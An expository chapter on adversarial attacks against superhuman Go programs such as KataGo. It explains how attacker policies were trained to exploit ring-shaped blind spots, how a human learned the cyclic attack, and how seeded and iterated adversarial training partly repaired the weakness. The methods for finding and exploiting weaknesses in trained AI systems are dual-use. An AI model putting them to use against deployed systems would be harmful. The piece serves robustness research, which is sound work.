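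Wu trained KataGo's strongest network for another week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the new self-play games began from the problem, and the other 30% were ordinary games that preserved the program's general skill. About a sixth of the games from the problem began at its first position. The rest began partway through variations that people had analysed or that KataGo had come to choose. Wu did not tell the program which moves people thought best, but he adjusted the compensation points so that KataGo evaluated each starting position as even. Otherwise, it could have won without finding the most precise moves.

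KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found over many years. One of the strangest, a move called the *guzumi*, appeared only in the last few days of training. KataGo also proposed three new moves in the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, but with the new moves KataGo favoured White by one or two.

That answer is still provisional. Early human study seemed to support the new moves, but Wu reported that KataGo badly misjudged some variations and needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move in others. In 2025, Shih and colleagues still described the computer analyses of the problem as inconclusive.

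The run is good evidence that frequency was a large part of the difficulty, because the training method stayed nearly the same and the main change was where the games began. The run does not show how much the human variations contributed. In the post, Wu asked whether a program that started only from the first position would explore enough to avoid getting stuck, but did not test this.

He later met a similar problem on a 9 by 9 board. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, he said KataGo's assessments of openings there kept changing, so he trained a network for several months on that board size alone, including many previously misjudged positions. The network became much better, but its estimates at the ends of many side variations were still doubtful.

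### Choosing where training games begin

Choosing starting positions changes p in the formula above. If a designer starts one game in a hundred from a position in the illustrative class, 10 million games contain at least 100,000 examples instead of 100, and the ratio of q to p falls from 97,000 to about 97. Researchers call this choice "search control", and several have tried to automate it.

KataGo's varied openings and branched games are a simple way to widen the range of positions self-play visits. Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit goes further. It keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or searches and starts many new games from positions drawn at random from that archive. At the end of training, four versions of Go-Exploit won 64% to 67% of their games against standard AlphaZero in 9 by 9 Go, and 59% to 64% in Connect Four. KataGo's scheme, tested on Connect Four, helped much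 less.

Wider coverage explains only some of this gain. Games that begin partway through are shorter, so for the same number of training positions, Go-Exploit's network had the results of about twice as many games to learn from.

A random draw from the archive also wastes effort late in training, when the program already plays most positions well. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, therefore begin games from positions where the program was badly wrong about the result. They measure this by a position's regret:

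regret = average of (V − z)² over the rest of the game

V is the search's value for the move it chose at each turn, and z is the final result, both from the same player's side. Suppose V is 0.8 for half the remaining turns and −1 for the rest, and the program loses. V differs from z by 1.8 in the first half and by 0 in the second, so the regret is half of 1.8², or 1.62. The regret is near zero when V stays close to z for all the remaining turns.

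Most positions have almost no regret, which makes a position's exact regret hard to predict. Tsai and colleagues instead trained an additional part of the network to rank positions by regret, including positions that appeared only in the search. The highest-ranked positions enter a small store, and half of all new games begin from positions in it. After each replay, the program updates the position's regret, so other positions gradually replace those it has mastered.

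On 9 by 9 Go, 10 by 10 Othello and 11 by 11 Hex, the method finished an average of 77 Elo points above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit, which corresponds to winning a little over 60% of games. A second experiment is more relevant to rare faults because it started from a strong 9 by 9 Go network that no longer made many mistakes. Further training with regret-guided starts raised the network's win rate against a KataGo network of similar size from 69.3% to 78.2%. The win rate was 70.2% after the same amount of ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2% after training with Go-Exploit.

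The outcome of one stored position depended on a *seki*, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other's stones because whoever moves first loses their own. The program's win rate from that position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds of training. It also rose from 47% to 85% in a different position with the same structure, so the program had learned more than the answer to a single position. All these tests used small boards, and nobody has yet shown gains this large on the full 19 by 19 board.

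All of these methods need a signal of which positions matter. Go-Exploit can restart only from positions that its games or searches have already reached. Regret measures the gap between the program's evaluation and the result of a self-play game, so it can miss an error that both copies of the program share. Suppose the network wrongly evaluates a White group as safe. The copy playing Black gives the capturing moves a low probability and plays elsewhere, so the group survives and scores for White. The result matches the evaluation, and the regret is close to zero. Random noise may sometimes lead Black to capture the group, which would make the regret large, but a capture that needs a long series of unlikely moves may never happen this way.

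The signal came from three centuries of human study for *Igo Hatsuyoron* 120 and from an exact solver for the endgames. KataGo's defeats provided another signal for its main training run. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the run began in December 2022 to include hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack.

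## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Researchers found the cyclic attack by training a second program whose only task was to beat KataGo. A policy trained to beat one fixed opponent is called an adversarial policy, and the opponent is called the victim. The adversary's results against the victim give a lower limit on the victim's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would gain against the victim than against a perfect player.

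Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the attacker plays each colour equally often. Two perfect players would average 0. An attacker that wins 97.3% of its games averages 0.973 − 0.027, so the victim's exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. Nobody can calculate the exact value for Go, because that would require the best possible opponent.

### Attacks on robots and on a copy of AlphaZero

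Some early attacks targeted simulated robots that competed in simple sports. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took policies that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, always against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. They then trained attackers against these fixed policies for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long.

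In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker from the self-play runs stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the attacker stopped it in 86%. The attacker dropped to the ground and stayed there in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing what it observed of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. This showed that the attacker had been winning because of what the runner saw. Strange behaviour alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the unblinded runner. The attacker had learned the particular strange positions that the runner handled badly.

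The method worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but attackers trained against two other victims did worse than ordinary opponents. None of these robots was superhuman, and a small change in a robot's movement can topple it. A Go program chooses among separate moves and looks ahead before each one, so it might have been much harder to beat this way.

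Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent against a private replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that in Go this opponent won 90% of games when the replica used no search, and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. The replica had never played a person, so they estimated its strength through chains of matches between other programs. Depending on the chain, the estimates ranged from the top 300 human players to slightly stronger than Lee Sedol. This left open whether a program far above human level could lose this way.

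### Training an attacker against KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but could not see the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass. KataGo's network stayed fixed throughout, so it could not learn from its defeats.

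The attacker trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, but played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The attacker's search also drew the opponent's replies from KataGo's own network, whereas an ordinary search looks for the best reply. It could therefore favor moves that are normally bad but work very well against KataGo. Suppose a move wins unless KataGo finds one particular reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 1%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an ordinary search with enough simulations would find the reply and value the move near −1. The attacker's search would value it at about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1), or 0.98.

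This models KataGo exactly only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that ran KataGo's full search at every simulated reply, but the compute it needed grew in proportion to KataGo's visits. Against a KataGo with 4,096 visits, it would have needed thousands of times as much compute as the simpler version, which they used for nearly all their results.

The attacker's network started with random values, which encouraged it to explore odd strategies but made it lose almost every early game. It could still learn from those losses because, like KataGo, it trained on targets beyond the result of the game. Wang and colleagues also started it against weak, early versions of KataGo and moved it on to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold, usually 50%. Once it could beat KataGo's strongest network playing without search, they gave KataGo more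 and more visits. The attacker's network stayed small, using about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's strongest network.

### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

In the first attack, the attacker secured one corner and let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, while placing a few scattered stones there. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead on points, because under the Tromp-Taylor rules the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring the empty points around them. Some Go players refused to count this attack because it was so strange.

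This attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average. KataGo lost one move later, by an average of 86 points.

The dispute was about the scoring, because human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead and given KataGo the win. According to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, some people in the Go community dismissed the first draft of the research because the attack seemed to rely on quirks of one set of rules. Others suggested that KataGo was passing as a kind of politeness, as a person might in a game already won.

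Wang and colleagues answered that they had turned off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as input, and no other rules were more common in its training than those used in the matches. Wu estimated that those exact rules made up a few percent of the training data. He estimated about 10%, or as much as 20%, when he included versions that differed only in details that should not matter for the attack.

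Losing to this attack was a real failure at the game KataGo had trained for and was set up to play, though the critics were right that the attack reveals little about how well KataGo judges a fight. A small amount of search was enough to prevent it. With eight visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% when the attacker modelled KataGo's search exactly. With 32 visits, KataGo was safe from the attack.

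Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside its completely secure territory. The attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. But passing is sometimes the right move. In a seki, for example, the rule forced KataGo to play and lose its stones. Another attacker, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions.

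### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker from scratch against the patched KataGo. It eventually learned to get KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, surround the ring from outside, and capture it. This schematic position shows the final stage, with X for Black, the victim, and O for White, the attacker:

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O . O X .
O X O O O X O
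O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

Black's ring of 16 stones has one liberty left, on the right. White's eight stones inside the ring also have one, in the middle. If White moves first, it fills the liberty on the right and captures the ring. If Black moves first, it can play in the middle, capture the eight stones, and save the ring. In real games, the rings are larger and less regular, and they start with more liberties. KataGo rates them as safe while its opponent takes those liberties away.

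The attacker used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. Wang and colleagues played these matches against KataGo with and without the passing rule, to check that the attack did not depend on the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
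| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows are imprecise because each comes from only 50 games. The 95% confidence interval for the 72% result is roughly 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable against a program that takes more than an hour per move at this setting on good home hardware.

Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, far more than the pass attack took. Most of it went to KataGo's own long searches in the later games. The attacker played about a million games, less than 2% of the number in KataGo's training. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

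At first, the attacker won by trapping large groups that were short of liberties, many of which were not rings. Those traps closed within a move or two, and KataGo avoided them when it searched. Later the attacker mainly trapped rings, and near the end of training it set traps that took longer to close. In games the attacker won against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save itself came on average about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six in a sample of games against KataGo with less search.

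More search did help KataGo. A Go expert on the team picked the last winnable position from each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker trained against deeper search created harder positions. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

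### One game from start to finish

Wang and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The attacker opened poorly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker began building, in one quarter of the board, a small group of stones that a normal player would consider dead. Elsewhere it mostly played close to the edges, so KataGo dominated the centre. The team suspects that this helped the attacker, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that ignoring moves there seemed safe.

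From move 74, the attacker used the supposedly dead stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left, which came to form a closed loop. The encirclement took about a hundred moves. KataGo could still have saved the group with a simple move, and it would then have won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo missed it, and the group was lost once the attacker played move 189. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

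In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture. The attacker's estimates change more gradually. The outcome is usually lopsided because the attacker gives up most of the board to set the trap. Most of the wins and most of the losses on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, are by more than 100 points.

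KataGo may have won some games without detecting the danger. In all ten of the attacker's losses that the team's expert examined, the attacker had built a ring or something one stone short of one. In four of them, the attacker could have captured the ring but played elsewhere, partly because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but usually with moves that were also a routine way to finish a won game.

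### An attacker that loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues checked whether the attacker could beat anyone other than KataGo, because its wins would not be evidence of blind spots if it had become the better Go player. Tony Wang, a Go novice who co-wrote the paper, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, he also beat the pass attacker twice, by more than 250 points each time.

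The team then put the cyclic attacker on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. The attacker was at a slight disadvantage because its search treated every human opponent as KataGo. But it had done badly even against some other versions of KataGo, so Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have made much difference.

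The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the attacker. A single scale of playing strength cannot describe this cycle. Such cycles also matter for the theory of when self-play works.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues next tried the same attacker, without further training, on two other programs that play above human level. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are far below 97% but still higher than those of the best human players, who almost never beat such programs. For comparison, a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would rank in about the top 250 in the world, as Tony Wang pointed out in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong.

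The low rates also understate how widely programs share the weakness, because the attacker had learned how KataGo plays and its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs. In the same discussion, Wu reported testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on individual positions with rings, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without help from a computer. This is the clearest evidence that the weakness is general. The LessWrong post describes the method roughly as follows. The player starts a small group inside the program's territory and lets the program surround it. The player then loosely surrounds the program's surrounding stones and fills their liberties while the program plays elsewhere.

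On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available there, which was based on KataGo. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits.

Pelrine then gave the KGS program three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won every time. A professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo received two stones from KataGo in their match. Other players have since used rings to beat several more programs, including China's FineArt, and the Go teacher Nick Sibicky has demonstrated the attack on video.

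Pelrine's wins show that the weakness is more serious than the trained attacker's results alone would suggest. He used an idea simple enough to remember and flexible enough to work against different programs and from different starting positions, whereas the attacker might have memorised sequences that happen to confuse one network. His wins also suggest that keeping a program private offers little protection, since someone could develop an attack on a public program and then try it on a private one.

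### Years of use without discovery

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness in that time.

This is less surprising because large rings are rare. In the LessWrong discussion, Wu estimated that they appear in fewer than one in a thousand games, not counting rings that are safe for other reasons. At the top professional level, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually reported as news. People who used KataGo to study good play were therefore testing it mostly on positions it already handled well. Someone who tried the attack by chance would also have had little encouragement, because KataGo's estimate would have shown them losing almost until the capture.

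### Whether such programs are superhuman

According to the LessWrong post, a strong human player can now reliably beat the strongest Go programs. Its author finds it particularly telling that the programs lose by misjudging whether a group of stones is alive, which is among the first things a person learns in Go. The author had been certain that the programs understood this, but concluded that they had learned something similar that works in almost every game but can fail badly.

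One commenter objected that people had not beaten KataGo by themselves, because they had used a strategy that a computer found with a substantial fraction of the computation used to train KataGo. The author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and that people would still credit a player with the win if he beat Magnus Carlsen by exploiting a flaw that a computer had found in one of Carlsen's openings. The commenter answered that it would be a borderline case if the player had first played millions of practice games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen.

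Both comparisons have some merit. Pelrine chose every move himself, and knowing an opponent's weaknesses is a normal part of competition. But the contest was uneven in a way that human matches are not, because a human who had lost fourteen games to the same trick would have started to watch for it, while KataGo's network could not change between games. Human players had also failed to find the trick for years before the computer discovered it.

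The people closest to the work now qualify the word "superhuman". Adam Gleave, who helped lead the research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (July 2024) that the team had started to call these programs "typically superhuman". Wu told the magazine that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Wu's version fits the evidence best. The KataGo that Pelrine beat was still far stronger than any professional at ordinary Go, and its record against professionals would not have suggested that an amateur could give it a nine-stone handicap and win.

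## Why the Go programs fail, and what further training repaired

David Wu, KataGo's author, thinks its networks misjudge rings because they learned a shortcut for judging groups that works on almost every other shape. He thinks the network's design and the rarity of rings in its training games both contribute. Researchers have since varied each factor, by building Go programs on a different kind of network and by adding rings to the training games.

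### Counting around a ring

The KataGo networks that lost to the original attack were convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network computes new numbers for every point on the board from those at the points right around it, so information about a distant stone travels mostly one point per layer.

Under that constraint, an easy way to judge a long group is to keep a running count of its liberties. Each stone adds its own liberties to the count from its neighbour on one side and passes the sum to its neighbour on the other. If a count of 3 arrives from the east and the stone touches one liberty, it passes 4 to the west. In the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, writing as lightvector, compared this to walking along the group in every direction until it ends. The total is right for a group that branches without forming a loop, because every walk reaches a dead end, but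 on a ring the walk keeps circling and counts the same liberties again.

The table uses the ring of 16 black stones from the diagram of the cyclic attack, at an earlier moment when the ring still has four liberties, each touching a different stone. It tracks the liberty count at a black stone that touches none of them, adding the counts that arrive from both sides. The middle column gives the count if a white stone breaks the ring by replacing another black stone that touches no liberty.

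| Steps of passing | Count on the broken ring | Count on the complete ring |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 16 |
| 48 | 4 | 24 |

Every 16 steps, the count goes all the way around the ring in each direction and adds each of the four liberties twice more. White needs four moves to capture the ring, but Black would have no urgent need to defend a group with 24 liberties.

The error is even simpler with eyes. If a ring has one eye, the network finds it once in each direction and counts two. Wu suspects that eyes are the clearer case, because a group with two or more eyes is alive almost regardless of what surrounds it. A group with many liberties can still die, so a high liberty count gives the network weaker evidence that the group is safe.

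This is a deliberate simplification. Wu expects real networks to track something vaguer than literal liberties, such as how many moves an opponent would realistically need to capture the group. The table illustrates the kind of mistake, and KataGo's actual numbers may look quite different.

Counting liberties correctly means counting each one once, which requires a record of those already counted. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a map of connected points and forget to mark the points already visited. Such code works only if the map has no loops. For a neural network, keeping a record takes up capacity and is harder to learn than the shortcut. The network also gains little from learning to do it, because large rings are rare and a ring whose liberties are miscounted is often alive anyway. Tiny loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble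 because they are extremely common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

In the LessWrong discussion, originally titled *Go has been un-solved*, Wu expressed more than 70% confidence that this account is broadly right.

### Breaking the ring with one stone

Wu checked the idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring, the misjudgement disappeared, even if the white stones inside remained surrounded. Moving most of the ring's liberties from outside it to next to the stones inside, or the reverse, made no difference. These results count against the suggestion that the surrounded stones, or the liberties they share with the ring, cause the error.

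Wang and colleagues made similar edits and looked at what changed inside the network. They built pairs of positions, one with a complete ring and one without, that differed only in the colour of one or two stones or the placement of one stone. The edits did not change the best moves, the liberty counts or the fate of any group, and changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

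Each layer of the network computes 256 channels, which are grids with one number for each point on the board. In the 26th layer, two channels stood out because they differed across the whole board between a position with a ring and the same position without one. Wang and colleagues also ran two versions of KataGo on the same ring position, one from before Wu added rings to its training and one from after, and the same two channels differed most. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe for other reasons. As a control, they edited a position whose ring was already broken, and the two channels did not stand out from the others.

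This is good evidence that the network responds to the closing of the loop itself, but weaker evidence for repeated counting, since nobody has worked out what the two channels compute. The error may also start before the 26th layer, because the versions trained on rings began to diverge clearly from the older ones around the 21st.

A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's LessWrong summary of its later experiments, argued instead that the attacks push the capture so many moves into the future that the network fails to detect it, and the search then skips the moves that would reveal it. Distance does matter, because the original attacker beat KataGo's deeper searches by setting traps that took longer to close. But Wang and colleagues' edits changed the network's evaluation without changing how far away the capture was, so distance doesn't explain the network's mistake, though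 it can explain why search often fails to correct it.

### Replacing the convolutional network

If the trouble came from passing information between neighbouring points, a transformer might avoid it. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each part of the board can use information from any other part within a single layer. Before anyone had tried this, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

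Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which divides the board into small square patches. The program learned only from games it played against itself. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

They then continued training the original cyclic attacker against the transformer program, which lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits per move, again by letting the attacker capture a ring. Even without the extra training, the original attacker won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits per move, although many amateurs can beat that attacker. The weakness appeared early in the program's training and showed no sign of shrinking. The program also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

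The attack took more computation than training its target. The target took 563 GPU-days to train, where a GPU-day is a day's work by one V100 graphics processor. The original attacker had taken 2,223 GPU-days to train, and adapting it took another 409. The experiment shows that a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network, but not that transformers can be beaten with little computation. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

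The commenter who had suspected convolution conceded the point but noted that the attack on the transformer looked different. Wu replied that it was still a cyclic attack, and that which variant an attacker settles on probably means little.

Convolution is not a necessary cause of the failure, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. Because both sides judge positions in the same way, a program can settle on a method that works when it plays itself but fails badly on rings.

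*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports a more encouraging result for architecture. It introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional layers, which pick up local shapes, with transformer layers, which make comparisons across the whole board. Both ResTNet and an ordinary convolutional network of the same depth played the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions that already contained rings, 30 times each.

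| Measure | Convolution only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the attacker | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Mean squared error on who will own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The improvement is large, and it required no extra examples of rings. But ResTNet's error was still high. The networks rate ownership from −1 to +1, so rating every stone 0, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. ResTNet's average error was about the same. The convolutional network's was much higher because it often gave strong ratings to the wrong player. Nobody trained a new attacker against ResTNet, so these results can't be compared directly with the 78% loss rate of Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which faced an attacker adapted to it.

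The comparison also makes it harder to blame self-play. Both of these networks learned from a million human games, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games to the attacker. It was small, so some of its losses may reflect general weakness. But large rings are rare in human games too, and that gap in the data seems to matter more than whether a program or a person produced the games.

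According to the KataGo project's training log, the first official release to support transformers came out in July 2026, and in August the project announced that its main training run was switching to them for self-play. The strongest network in that run is now a transformer. AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights since it adopted the new networks. Nobody appears to have published a test of them on rings. A good result would be hard to interpret, because the main run had added rings to its training data years before the switch.

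### Starting training games from rings

Wu's explanation suggests fixing the problem by making rings less rare in training. Beginning in December 2022, he had a small share of KataGo's self-play games start from positions based on the cyclic attack. This is seeded self-play, which Tseng and colleagues call positional adversarial training when the positions come from a known attack. Wu spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with eyes that look false but are real. With these examples included, the network could not succeed by treating every ring as dead.

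At first, about 0.08% of games started this way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. By late 2023, about 14% of KataGo's self-play games began from custom positions of some kind, including difficult openings such as the flying dagger.

Two months after the change, Wu reported that KataGo's judgement of many rings had changed dramatically and that each new network was still improving on the last. Since so few added games had such an effect, he concluded that dangerous rings must have been much rarer still in ordinary self-play. The added games also began with the ring already on the board, so they went straight to the decisive stage.

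The original attacker had won all 50 test games against the last network from before the change, but against a network from May 2023 it won only 5.9% of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it began to win again. It still captured rings, but it now tended to build them along the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

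Tseng and colleagues repeated this against later networks, which had trained on rings for longer. The table gives the results of the new cyclic attackers, with the May 2023 figures from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
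| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The attackers differed, and some were luckier in what they found, so the rising win rates don't mean that KataGo was getting worse. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that KataGo's training had closed off many alternatives. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network built a larger, oblong ring. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, it won 35% of the time, compared with 27% for the attacker trained against that network.

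In between, in February 2024, Wu had added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. The attacker that had won 65% of games against the December network won only 3% against the May network. Finding the replacement attacker took 293 GPU-days of further training, less than 1% of the computation used to train the May network. The replacement built on what earlier attackers had learned, and including their training raises the share to 9%.

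### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build rings. It learned to make KataGo give up two stones for no reason, without building rings, and it won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier whole-board position. Suppose KataGo plays White and has a single stone in a tight space. White adds a second stone next to it, and Black captures both by playing one stone. White would normally capture that stone in return, but superko forbids it because the board would return to its position before White added the second stone. The attacker sets up the game so that one of its dead groups comes back to life when White can't recapture.

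The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The gift would not have helped White even without superko.

Wu found from the network's raw outputs that changing the superko rule made no difference to its predictions in these positions. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from ordinary games. Which superko rule is in force almost never affects the best move. The shape in the gift attack comes up fairly often, but usually with the moves in a different order, so that giving up the stones does no harm. KataGo had therefore trained on plenty of games with the rule and plenty with the shape, but not enough in which the two came together in the order that matters. Counting how often each feature appears in training would not have revealed this gap.

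More search defends against the gift attack much more easily than the cyclic one, because the gift attack's blunder plays out within two or three moves. Retraining worked too. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the attacker lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network, again with 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add an attack to KataGo's training only after it had appeared. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of the attackers with iterated adversarial training, which automates the process. They started with the 2022 KataGo network that had lost to the original attack. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new defender.

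The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker, a far larger share than in KataGo's own training, and the rest against itself to keep its general skill. The games began from the normal start of play, so nobody had to choose positions by hand. After nine rounds, the defender could beat all the attackers it had trained against, but it still lost a few percent of these games, even though the attackers play very poor Go.

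The attacker from the ninth round, which the defender had not trained against, won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. In training, the attacker had never faced an opponent using more than 512 visits. Training the attacker and all its predecessors took 26% as much computation as training the defender.

All nine attackers captured rings. They differed mainly in where the ring lay and what they built inside it. Some built a large group and others a very small one, and several relied on *ko*, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a single stone. The last attacker settled on a small diamond. A person who can stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but the defender had to learn to stop many of them separately.

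Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without access to the intermediate defenders, as an outsider might. They won 81% and 91% of games against the final defender when it used 512 visits. The weaker attacker exploited a shape called the bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a gap between them, normally an excellent way to keep stones connected. If the opponent plays in the gap, the defender can connect through the remaining space. The attacker lets the defender build a ring with several of these joints, surrounds it, and then threatens to cut one. The defender makes the usual connecting move, which lets the attacker capture the ring on the next turn. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing one of the attacker's many exposed stones instead.

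Both of these attackers did poorly against deeper search, winning only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. Further training might have raised those win rates. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so a plateau in an attacker's results is weak evidence that the defender is safe.

The final defender was more robust but weaker in ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from, with 4,096 visits on each side. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss of strength and were willing to accept it. To keep the experiment simple, they had also switched off several of KataGo's methods for varying its training games, so training against the attackers may not explain all of the decline.

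### What the repairs achieved

The nine rounds give some grounds for optimism, because a little training makes an attack mostly harmless once someone has found it. All the defence training together took 282 GPU-days, while the attack training took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defender needed eight GPU-days to learn to resist the latest attacker, and training the next attacker took 1,195. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a program might become fully robust if it could train against a large enough collection of attacks. The main obstacle in their experiment was the compute needed to find them.

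*Beyond the Board* also reports that finding a new attack on a defended program takes more computation than attacking the original KataGo, most clearly when the defender searches deeply. With less search, the results are mixed. After 500 GPU-days, the bamboo-joint attacker was winning more than 60% of games against the final defender at 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended KataGo. The ratio of 18 to 1 also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a defender has to resist every attack that someone might find.

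The less hopeful interpretation is that the programs never learned a general concept of a ring. If training on some rings had taught them to count each liberty once, changing a ring's size or the stones inside it should have made little difference. But small variations were enough to restore high win rates against the programs. They seem to have kept the faulty method and learned a growing list of exceptions.

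Wu's account of the variety of rings helps explain this. A ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring's survival may depend on a race for liberties against a group outside, on making eyes, or on both. Each group can have a different number of liberties, and ko fights can change how many of them count. Together, these features produce an enormous number of situations. Ordinary fights also vary enormously, but self-play explores them well enough, and what a network learns from them doesn't carry over sufficiently to rings. Each attacker will find one or two of the resulting flaws more or less by chance and then stop looking, because it is already winning.

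Each repair added a useful number of examples of some rings that had been almost absent from training, but left others nearly as rare as before. Both interpretations are therefore partly right. The repairs worked on the situations they added and on very similar ones, but they generalized much less than a person would expect.

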